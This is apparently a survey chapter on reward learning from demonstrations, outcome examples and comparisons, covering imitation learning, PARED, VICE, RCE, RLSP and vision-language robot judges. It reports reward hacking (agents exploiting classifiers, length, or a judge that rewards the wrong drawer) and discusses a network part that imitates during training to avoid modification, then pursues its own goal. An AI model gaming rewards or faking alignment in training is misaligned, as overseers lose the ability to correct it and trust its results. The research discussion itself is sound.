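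Another argument is that a goal-directed part of the network might imitate people during training only to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would need to believe that its world continues after the next training update, and predicting a person's next action doesn't require that belief. Their second reply is that the part's only useful work during training would be to approve the output of whatever does the imitating. A constant "yes" would do this equally well, so training should gradually remove the goal-directed part. They consider this second reply inconclusive because it depends on how developers build the network.

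Their conclusion concerns only extinction, and it assumes that the imitation is good, which is least certain in situations unlike the demonstrations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for those situations. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks for help.

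For example, suppose one model assigns probability 0.95 to the owner going round the rug and 0.05 to crossing it, while another assigns 0.70 and 0.30. The robot goes round with probability 0.70, crosses with probability 0.05, and asks the owner with the remaining 0.25. As the models come to agree, it asks less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability stays bounded with the imitator in charge. The proof covers settings where the imitator can't start over after a mistake.

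In a toy travel agency, the imitator chose restaurants for clients who would leave if its recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run and lost no clients.

### Must a useful system do better than people?

One objection to pure imitation is that people want machines to do things that people cannot do themselves. Developers of language models usually compromise by training a model to predict human text, then using reinforcement learning to raise a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new model often takes actions that were improbable under the original.

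This compromise may not preserve the imitator's safety. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a cautious imitator in an unfamiliar situation can't rule out actions that the person would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that takes the action every time incurs a penalty of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, multiplied by the weight the designers chose. The penalty would be infinite if it compared the agent with the person, whose probability of taking the action is zero.

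The paper proves a general version for an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data. After a new event that is simple to describe, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward with only a small penalty for departing from the imitator. Extra demonstrations barely help, because simple new events keep happening. In an experiment, the language model Mixtral, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, also exploited this kind of uncertainty, with bad but not catastrophic results. The paper proposes measuring the penalty against an imitator that asks for help, because such an imitator gives zero probability to any action that at least one of its plausible models rules out.

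Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip experiment, argues in *Learn policies or goals?*, an essay on the website Arbital, that nobody has to choose between the two approaches. His alternative to IRL is an agent that takes whichever action its overseer would most approve of. The agent predicts how the overseer would judge its actions, whereas cloning copies the overseer's own actions. Both methods learn what to do directly, without treating an inferred goal as final, so his argument is relevant to cloning too.

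Critics had told Christiano that goals are simpler to learn than policies, that data about goals are more plentiful, and that approval can never exceed the overseer's judgement. He answers the first two by noting that an agent seeking approval can use IRL itself to work out what the overseer wants and act on it, so over time it should do about as well as an agent built around IRL. It needs only enough feedback to confirm that the overseer approves of actions that lead to the outcomes they want. It can also depart from the inferred reward when it predicts that people would object to the result, whereas an agent that treats that reward as its final objective has no reason to.

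The third criticism is harder to answer. Christiano proposes that the overseer judge actions with help from another approval-seeking agent, so that together they can assess a system more capable than the overseer alone. IRL would instead exceed human performance by separating the rational part of human behaviour from the part that reflects error or limited ability, then keeping the first and replacing the second with better planning. Christiano finds this appealing but doubts that anyone will soon find a correct way to separate the two, if one exists. Neither proposal removes the difficulty, because the first requires trustworthy help with judging and the second requires an accurate model of human error.

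### Fine-tuning a language model is cloning

The choice between copying and inferring also arises when developers train a chatbot on expert answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the usual first step, supervised fine-tuning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and fine-tuning maximises

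log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the expert's answer. This is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss.

The same answers can also be used to infer a reward. Zeng and colleagues assume that an expert gives answer a to prompt s with probability proportional to π⁰(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/β), where π⁰ is a default policy and β controls how closely the expert keeps to it. The training algorithm then searches for the r that makes the demonstrations most probable. This is the Boltzmann-rational model with π⁰ in place of a uniform distribution over answers.

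Learning a reward first tends to work better in practice than copying the demonstrations, but it is not obvious why. A reward model learned from a set of answers cannot contain more information about the expert than the answers do, and reinforcement learning against that model adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. The usual argument for interaction, that a policy learns to recover from its own mistakes, doesn't explain the advantage well, because a language model ordinarily can't delete a bad token after writing it.

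Swamy and colleagues found the most support for the idea that a good answer is often easier to recognise than to write. A policy for a robot in a room of 100 squares must specify an action for every square, but the reward may need only the values of g and k and the penalty for each step. If a network needs fewer examples to learn a simpler function, it will learn the reward more accurately than the policy. Reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are best for some simple reward, which excludes many policies that copying the demonstrations might have produced.

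They tested this by training language models to summarise online posts, using people's comparisons of summaries. Both routes used the same data, starting model and optimiser. The route through a reward model did better by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap hardly changed when they varied the amount of data. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries as well as one of the same size, which is to be expected if judging summaries is easier than writing them.

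Two further experiments removed the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. The first limited summaries to two words, which made writing one about as easy as judging one, and the reward model's advantage fell to about 1 point. The second scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which counts the words that match a human-written summary in the same order. Learning to judge by that rule in effect requires learning the human summary, which the model could then write out. The reward model gave no advantage in this experiment.

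These experiments used comparisons, but Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. It implies that inferring a reward should help most when good answers are scarce, and hard to write but easy to judge.

### PARED: a reward from eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tried this with expert answers. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers:

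- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, which another language model, Gemma 3 27B, assigns on a scale from 1 to 10
- the proportions of five topics, which a standard statistical method finds in the text
- the answer's length in tokens, divided by 2,048

A logistic discriminator then estimates the probability D that an answer came from the expert:

D = σ(w · P₂(z) + b)

Here z is the list of eight numbers, P₂(z) extends that list with their squares and pairwise products, w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The reward is log D. Each weight in w belongs to a named feature or a pair of them, so a person can tell from the weights what the reward favours. As in adversarial IRL, training alternates between refitting the discriminator on the model's latest answers and using reinforcement learning to raise log D, with a KL penalty.

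Despite the paper's title, the expert was GPT-5.1. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children, which gave 4,000 demonstrations. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to answer both. For each audience, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's answers on 400 new prompts. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers left out pairs on which the two verdicts disagreed.

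| Training | Win rate with 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate with 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the average of helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% | – |

DPO trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Here, GPT-5.1 wrote the better answer in each pair and the model itself wrote the worse one.

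With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED added 6.8 points to fine-tuning, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Its lead over DPO is less certain because their intervals do overlap (83.0% to 88.2% for PARED and 78.9% to 84.7% for DPO). With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning even on its own, which fits the idea that learning a simple reward takes fewer examples than learning a policy.

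PARED also drew on judgement from outside the demonstrations, through Gemma's scores. Those scores alone do not explain the gain, since simply maximising them after fine-tuning made the model worse (last row of the table). The weights that PARED learned from GPT-5.1's answers therefore mattered for Qwen.

The result held only partly when Gemma 3 4B replaced Qwen. Fine-tuning alone won 50.1% of comparisons and adding PARED raised this to 61.8%, but most of the gain came from the answers for children. Maximising the two scores directly reached 75.9%. On a different set of prompts, with demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen won 71.7% of comparisons with PARED alone, 66.6% with both PARED and fine-tuning, and 56.1% with fine-tuning alone.

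### Telling the expert apart is easier than choosing an answer

The reward can also choose among finished answers without further training. Wiliński and colleagues fitted discriminators to separate GPT-5.1's answers from GPT-OSS-20B's. They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen GPT-5.1 answer scores higher than a randomly chosen GPT-OSS-20B answer. The AUC was 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children, compared with 0.5 for chance.

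For each new prompt, the researchers then drew 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B and compared the one the discriminator scored highest with another chosen at random. The highest-scoring answer won only 58.2% of these comparisons. For adults the figure was 54.1%, which is consistent with chance.

A reward that distinguishes the expert's answers from the model's may still not identify the best of the model's own answers. Suppose the expert's answers usually score 8 for helpfulness and the model's usually score 6. Helpfulness then separates the two sources well, but it doesn't help choose among 16 model answers that all score 6. Wiliński and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's answers to any one prompt were much alike, and suggest this as a plausible reason for the small gain. A high AUC may also come partly from features that identify GPT-5.1's answers without making them better. Similar candidates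 limit reinforcement learning less, because it can gradually move the model towards answers that it would rarely have produced before.

### What happened when length earned reward

The discriminator had learned that longer answers were more likely to be the expert's. For adults, its weights were +2.57 on length and +2.75 on the square of length. If nothing else changes, lengthening an answer from 574 tokens to 1,480 multiplies the discriminator's odds that the answer is the expert's by about ten.

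Wiliński and colleagues trained a fine-tuned model on this reward, using a discriminator that they fitted once and then froze. The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The AUC fell to 0.076, so the model's answers outscored the expert's in about 92% of pairs. The win rate against the starting model was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% for fine-tuning alone. When they instead refitted the discriminator throughout training, answers stayed near 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54 and the win rate was 85.8%.

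Removing length from the features worked nearly as well. The fine-tuned model then reached 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one. Without fine-tuning, PARED reached 84.6% with seven features and 72.1% with all eight. Refitting prevented the collapse, but in this case the choice of features mattered more. Wiliński and colleagues report a related finding by Damani and colleagues (2026), whose discriminators also exploited length when given whole stories and trained more stably when given only summary features.

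### Other rewards learned from expert answers

Wiliński and colleagues compare PARED with three other methods that learn from expert answers. Sun and van der Schaar's Inverse-RLignment (2024) also trains a discriminator, but its positive examples are answers from the fine-tuned model and its negative examples are answers from the model before fine-tuning. Because the two models are closely related, the discriminator should be less likely to learn to recognize an answer's source instead of its quality. The reward then stays fixed and is used to pick the best of several answers, so this method has not been put through the test that PARED's frozen reward failed.

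RARO (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains the policy alongside a critic that compares an expert's answer with the policy's. It is designed for learning reasoning in subjects where no program can check the result. Comparing pairs may suit these subjects better than scoring answers one at a time, because the critic always has a good answer to the same question as a reference.

EBFT, by Jelassi and colleagues (2026), uses no discriminator. It passes expert answers and the model's new answers through a frozen language model and rewards the new answers for producing similar average activations (the internal numbers the network computes as it processes text). Its objective also includes the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The activations can capture far more of an answer than PARED's eight features, including qualities nobody thought to name, but people can't interpret them as they can PARED's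 weight on length. If the expert's answers were good because they were funny or well organised, none of PARED's features would measure that directly, and its reward could reflect those qualities only where they correlated with something the features do measure.

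## How can examples of finished outcomes replace demonstrations?

A person may not know how to steer a seven-jointed robot arm, and so can't demonstrate how to put a cup in a cupboard. But they can put the cup there by hand and photograph the result. The photographs show which states count as finished, and the robot learns from practice which actions lead to them.

### Training a classifier and rewarding its score

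The plainest way to use the photographs has four steps:

1. Collect photographs of the cup in the cupboard as examples of success.
2. Let the robot move at random and record the states it reaches as examples of failure.
3. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that a state is a success.
4. Use that probability as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Fu and colleagues (2018) point out that an agent can exploit such a classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. When the failure examples come from a robot moving at random, they mostly show its arm near the starting position, so the classifier learns only that states like those are failures. Its training data never include the cup balanced on top of the cupboard, or the gripper covering the camera. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it will tend to find any such state that happens to get one. The classifier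 has stopped learning by then, so the robot can keep collecting the reward without ever delivering the cup.

Adding up the scores can also reward the robot for not finishing the task. Suppose an attempt ends as soon as the cup is in the cupboard, which earns the robot 1 point. If the classifier gives a score of 0.5 to a cup halfway through the cupboard door, the robot can earn 5 points by holding it there for ten steps. Fu and colleagues mention a similar case from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, in which a vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt can dump the dirt and pick it up again.

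### Treating the reward as the probability of an event

Fu and colleagues' own method, VICE (variational inverse control with events), gives the reward a precise meaning. An event e, such as the cup being in the cupboard, either happens or doesn't happen at each step, and the reward is the logarithm of its probability:

r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a)

A certain event earns 0, an event with probability 0.5 earns −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 earns −4.6. Logarithms add where probabilities multiply, so the total reward is the logarithm of the probability that the event happens at every step. That suits a task such as keeping a car from crashing, but the cup can't be in the cupboard from the start. VICE therefore lets the designer choose a query:

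- ALL asks for the event at every step.
- AT asks for it at one particular step, such as the last.
- ANY asks for it at least once.

The choice can change which behaviour is best, as three imaginary attempts of three steps each show.

| Behaviour | Probability of the event at each step | ALL | AT the last step | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the cup halfway into the cupboard | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
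| Put the cup away at the last step | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Put the cup away, then take it out again | 0.1, 0.95, 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.96 |

ALL ranks the robot that hesitates at the cupboard door highest, because the other two attempts contain steps at which the cup is almost certainly not put away. ANY ranks the robot that takes the cup out again highest, because one moment of success is enough. The owner wants to find the cup in the cupboard afterwards, so they should choose AT.

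To plan for a query, the robot works backwards from the end of the attempt:

ALL: Q(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

ANY: Q(s, a) = log( p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) × E[exp V(s′)] )

Here exp V(s′) is the probability of satisfying the query from the next state onward. ALL multiplies the probability that the event happens now by the probability that it keeps happening. ANY adds the probability that the event happens now to the probability that it first happens later. AT uses the same equation as ALL, but counts the reward only at the chosen step.

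Fu and colleagues tried both equations on a simulated arm that throws a block at a target, using event probabilities set by hand. The block's average distance from the target was about the same under ALL (0.59) and ANY (0.61), but its minimum distance was smaller under ANY (0.25) than under ALL (0.36). The results varied enough across five runs that this difference is only suggestive.

Inverse reinforcement learning corresponds to the ALL query, in which the person makes the event happen at every step. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the person's trajectories then follow the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. Every step is evidence about the event, so the robot needs the whole recording. Under AT or ANY, the person only has to make the event happen once, so the robot can learn from the states in which it happened.

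### Why fresh examples of failure help

VICE learns the event's probability with the same kind of discriminator as AIRL, but uses outcome examples instead of demonstrations. As in AIRL, the discriminator keeps training on the robot's latest attempts. If the robot discovers that covering the camera scores well, its next attempts will contain many states with a covered camera. The discriminator then trains on these states as failures and lowers their score, whereas a fixed classifier would keep scoring them highly.

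Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. A point had to get through a small maze, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away, and an arm had to push a cylinder into place. They used 1,000 outcome examples for the maze, 500 for the ant and 10,000 for the arm. A third agent received the true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 everywhere else. The table gives the average final distance from the goal, so lower is better.

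| Task and query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant barely got closer to its goal under ALL, and under ANY it ended up further away than it started. VICE brought it most of the way to the goal.

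VICE also beat the true signal on two of the tasks, though the true signal worked better in the maze. The true signal is 0 until the ant first reaches the goal region, so until then it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A learned probability can rise gradually as the ant gets nearer. VICE's lead over the true signal on the ant task is less secure than its lead over the fixed classifier, because the ant's results with the true signal varied widely over the five runs (the standard deviation was 1.35 under ALL). On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward that measured the distances between arm, cylinder and goal.

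### Learning a value function without a reward

VICE learns a reward and then a policy to maximize it. Eysenbach and colleagues remove the reward with recursive classification of examples (RCE), which trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether the task will be done at some future moment if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy.

"Some future moment" has an exact meaning. Pick a step at random, choosing the present step with probability 1 − γ, the next with probability (1 − γ)γ, the one after with probability (1 − γ)γ², and so on. Call it a success if the task is done at that step. The classifier separates the state–action pairs that lead to success from ordinary ones, with the successful pairs weighted by the overall probability of success. The best possible classifier is then

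C = p(s, a | success) p(success) / [p(s, a | success) p(success) + p(s, a)]

Dividing C by 1 − C gives p(s, a | success) p(success) / p(s, a). By Bayes' theorem, this equals p(success | s, a), so the classifier's odds equal the probability of future success.

That probability follows a simple recursion. The random moment is the present step with probability 1 − γ. Otherwise it lies in the future, and the same question arises again from the next state. The odds therefore satisfy a Bellman equation, which is an equation that defines the value of one state through the value of the next:

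C/(1 − C) at (s, a) = (1 − γ) p(e = 1 | s) + γ E[C/(1 − C) at (s′, a′)]

Suppose the robot is on a path of three squares with the cupboard at the last one, and γ = 0.9. The task is done only at the cupboard, where the robot then stays. Let x be the odds at the cupboard.

- At the cupboard, x = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x, so x = 1.
- One step away, the odds are 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- Two steps away, they are 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

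The odds rise towards the cupboard, so a robot that always picks the action with the highest C walks there. If the task counted as done for only a single step, the odds would be 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the robot would still walk to the cupboard.

The robot doesn't know p(e = 1 | s), so it can't calculate these odds directly. RCE instead trains the classifier on two kinds of data. Each outcome example is labeled "success" with weight 1 − γ. Each state from the robot's practice is labeled both "failure" with weight 1 and "success" with weight γw, where w is the classifier's current odds for the next state. One step from the cupboard, w is 1, so the weights are 0.9 for success and 1 for failure. The best C is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, and its odds are 0.9, as the Bellman equation requires. The weights are correct only under an assumption about how often the person visits each state, because the examples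 alone don't determine each state's probability of success.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to the right odds when the states fit in a finite table, and that choosing the action with the highest C never makes the policy worse.

### How recursive classification performed

RCE outperformed every earlier method tested, including VICE, on seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 outcome examples each. In five of the tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer, push a puck, lift an object, close a box or move an object between bins. The other two were opening a door and hammering a nail. None of the other methods made any progress on hammering or on moving the object between bins. The strongest competitor, SQIL, gives a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to everything else, and it made progress on only the two easiest tasks. All the methods could solve a simple reaching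 task, so the failures probably did not come from faulty code.

On some tasks, RCE did about as well with far fewer examples, using 20 for pushing and one for opening the drawer.

The examples gave the robot more help than a photograph of the finished task might. In the drawer examples, the gripper was already touching the handle, which hints at how to open the drawer. The door and hammer examples came from the last 50 observations of recorded demonstrations. The robot did not see the earlier steps, but someone had been able to do the tasks, so the experiments don't fully test the case in which nobody can demonstrate the task.

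Three further tasks used camera images. In one, the arm had to reach an object whose size changed with every attempt, so it could not exactly reproduce any example image. RCE still learned the task, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a fixed target. RCE and the other methods all failed on image versions of the seven harder tasks.

RCE also failed when Eysenbach and colleagues gave it states from throughout expert demonstrations instead of finished outcomes. The training rule helps explain this because it labels every example a "success". A state where the gripper is still moving toward the drawer would therefore count as a finished job, which would weaken the training signal for opening the drawer. SQIL, which was designed for full demonstrations, also did better with outcome examples alone.

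The classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the robot succeeded. For moving an object between bins, they were so low that the researchers used the higher of the algorithm's two classifier predictions instead of the lower one it normally uses. Poor calibration does little harm when the robot only compares actions, because it only needs to know how they rank. It would matter if the robot used the same probabilities to decide whether to ask its owner for help.

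### What an untouched room reveals

A photograph of the cup in the cupboard doesn't show what the owner took for granted, such as not breaking anything on the way. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) looked for this information in the initial state of the room. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. Alice has been walking about the room for some time and would probably have broken the vase by now if she didn't care about it. Since the vase is intact, the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it.

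Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), makes this reasoning exact. Let s₀ be the room as the robot finds it and θ the weights of Alice's reward function. Then

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ)

where the sum runs over every past trajectory τ that ends in s₀. The probability of each trajectory comes from the Boltzmann-rational model, and RLSP looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable. To improve θ, it treats each possible past as if it were a demonstration, calculates the update that maximum-entropy IRL would make, and weights that update by how probable the past is given s₀. It is inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations that nobody recorded.

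A state is informative about a person's preferences when it would be unusual under most reward functions. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, contrast the intact vase with a dusty one. Vases gather dust whatever Alice wants, so dust is not evidence of her preferences. Keeping a vase intact takes some effort, which suggests that she wants it intact. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. It could not have formed on its own, so somebody must have cared about it.

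The same reasoning determines what the robot can learn about the rug from a photograph. Shah and colleagues note that Alice's feelings about carpets hardly matter in their example, because the room would look the same whatever she felt. Jeon and colleagues describe a carpet that does show footprints, so a pristine surface is good evidence that people have avoided it.

We can calculate the difference for the cup. As in the Bayesian IRL example, the robot starts by treating k = 0 and k = 5 as equally likely, but now it sees only a photograph of the cup in the cupboard, taken after the owner's trip.

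| What the photograph shows | Its probability if k = 0 | Its probability if k = 5 | Resulting probability that k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean rug, and crossing never leaves a mark | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Clean rug, and crossing leaves a mark half the time | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Clean rug, and crossing always leaves a mark | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Footprints on the rug | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

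If crossing leaves no mark, the photograph is almost equally likely under both values of k, so the robot learns almost nothing about the rug. If crossing always leaves a mark, the robot learns as much from a clean rug as from watching the owner go round it. A clean rug can also be evidence about several trips. If marks last and the robot knows that the owner has made two trips, a clean rug raises the probability of k = 5 to 0.98, as two demonstrations would.

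Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds by adding its inferred reward to an incomplete instruction. They compared it with a method that penalises any departure from the initial state and another that penalises any loss of states the robot could have reached. All three avoided the vase. In a room with a moving toy train, the method that penalised departures from the initial state broke the train immediately, because that stopped it from moving. RLSP and the other method left the train alone.

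A robot can sometimes infer what to do from the state of a room, but it can't learn this from penalties on change. In another test, the robot had no instructions and found two apples in a basket near some apple trees. Using RLSP, it inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and picked more, whereas with the methods that penalise change it did nothing.

RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would reasonably have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared, and the robot walked through it. This result assumes that the robot knows where Alice started. If she could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes pass the vase, and finding it intact is evidence that she cared.

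The algorithm also needs an exact model of how the room works and a list of features a programmer has chosen. Without the model, the robot can't tell which aspects of the room people caused. The state of a room also depends on more than its owner's wishes. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that if Alice's room is messy, RLSP will not infer that she wants it clean, even if she has just asked the robot to tidy up.

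### Vision-language models as judges

VICE and RCE need a new set of examples for every task. Many robot builders now use a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, to check whether a recorded attempt carried out a written instruction. One model can check many tasks, and its output can serve as a reward, a filter for training data or a signal to try again. Developers still use examples of finished tasks, but to train this model.

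Most recordings of robots show successes, so such a judge has few failures to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures from recordings of successes by replacing the instruction with one the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off before the task was done. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes from real robots and found that none did well on every kind of task. Their own two models came first and fourth. On real robots, training with rewards from the larger of the two produced more successes than using rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but fewer than using rewards from people.

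In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated strongly with how well robots learned from that judge (r = 0.83). Robots also learned faster from a judge trained to score progress from 1 to 5 than from one trained only to classify attempts as successes or failures.

A judge that does well on its developers' own test may do much worse elsewhere. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models as judges of 2,197 attempts from 14 independent sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The larger RoboReward model scored 0.62, while the general-purpose model that Lee and colleagues built it from scored 0.68. The other four specialised judges also scored below the models they were built from,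 two of them by a negligible margin.

RoboFAC, a specialised judge, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, it labelled 58 as failures, so its high score had come largely from labelling almost every attempt a failure.

The judges did best when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, and worst when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole. None scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks that depended on contact. Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning of one model, Gemma 4 31B, and found that it tended to call an attempt a success when it was in doubt. In one attempt, the model reported success although the gripper had never closed on the grapes it was meant to pick up. One camera angle made the robot appear to be holding them,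 but two others showed them still on the table. The researchers followed no fixed procedure when reading the reasoning, so their finding doesn't show how common the bias is.

Judging outcomes is difficult partly because the decisive detail may cover only a few dozen pixels. When Gemini first selected the relevant region and then judged only that region, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The change corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

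*VLAW* (2026) reports the same bias towards success in a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which produced too many false positives when asked for a plain yes or no. The researchers greatly reduced these by counting an attempt as a success only when the model's probability for "yes" was above 0.8. A higher threshold can also reject real successes, but that is a reasonable trade-off when a robot will treat every accepted attempt as something to repeat.

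Newer models are much better on some robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested several on 268 attempts by low-cost SO-101 arms and on 459 attempts, mostly by other robots, from other laboratories. Chen also trained a judge, RoboJev-27B, partly on recordings from the SO-101 setting.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, SO-101 | Balanced accuracy, other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
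| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The model from which Chen built RoboJev-27B | 88.1% | 79.4% |

The first three models saw four frames of each attempt, while the last two saw ten frames and sometimes extra camera views, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But the drop between the columns is large for every model. Even the best judge was wrong about roughly one attempt in five from the other laboratories. Chen's extra training helped on the SO-101 and made no clear difference elsewhere.

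Chen found that RoboJev-27B judged attempts from other laboratories less accurately from the final frame alone than from ten frames. The probability that it scored a random success above a random failure was 0.776 with the final frame and 0.890 with ten. Chen also reports that a person who watched 200 videos from public collections found the outcome unclear in 65 of them, so a judge that gives a confident verdict on one of those 65 is guessing.

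### When a judge rewards the wrong drawer

An average error rate doesn't show which mistakes a robot will learn to make. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a vision-language judge called Robometer as the reward. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9. When the reward was the simulator's true record of the middle drawer, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures didn't clearly change.

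The effect carried over to a real robot arm. After training on Robometer's scores, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of its attempts. Successes also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so someone tracking only the success rate would have thought the training was going well.

Robometer barely distinguished successes from failures involving the wrong drawer. It scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer failure with probability 0.539, where chance would be 0.5. The same probability calculated over all failures, which is the usual measure of accuracy, was 0.850, because only about one in six failures involved the wrong drawer and most of the others achieved little and scored low. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Reinforcement learning moves a policy towards whatever scores above its usual attempts, so it made both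 successes and wrong-drawer failures more common.

This suggests a check that needs no training. Luo and colleagues run the original policy once, label the attempts, and compare the average scores of wrong-object failures and the attempts those failures could replace. If the failures score higher, they predict that training will make them more common. The prediction held in all nine of their studies. In a task of stacking a red cube, the check flagged one of three arrangements before training. Wrong-cube stacks then rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

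They also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object not named in the instruction back where it had started, rendered the images again and gave them to Robometer. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, because the new images showed it in its original position. Wrong-drawer failures stayed close to their original rate in simulation, and on the real arm they came to 10.8%. But the restored images also hide any damage the robot does to other objects while succeeding, so a robot that trampled a rug while delivering a cup would get the same score as one that went round the rug.

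## What do comparisons reveal that demonstrations and outcomes do not?

Suppose the robot delivers the cup twice, once across the rug and once around it, and the owner says the second was better. The owner didn't have to perform the task or photograph the result. But the answer carries only one bit of information, and the robot needs a rule that connects the answer to the reward function.

### Turning judgements into a reward

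Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of two attempts, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Only the gap between the returns matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

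A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that an algorithm fits to such judgements. For each comparison, the algorithm tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

In the cup example, with k starting at 0, the model gives a probability of σ(6 − 8) = 0.12 that the owner prefers going round, and the owner's answer produces a loss of 2.13. Raising k to 5 increases the probability to 0.95 and reduces the loss to 0.05. As with demonstrations, k keeps rising unless the owner sometimes prefers crossing. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest return under the fitted reward.

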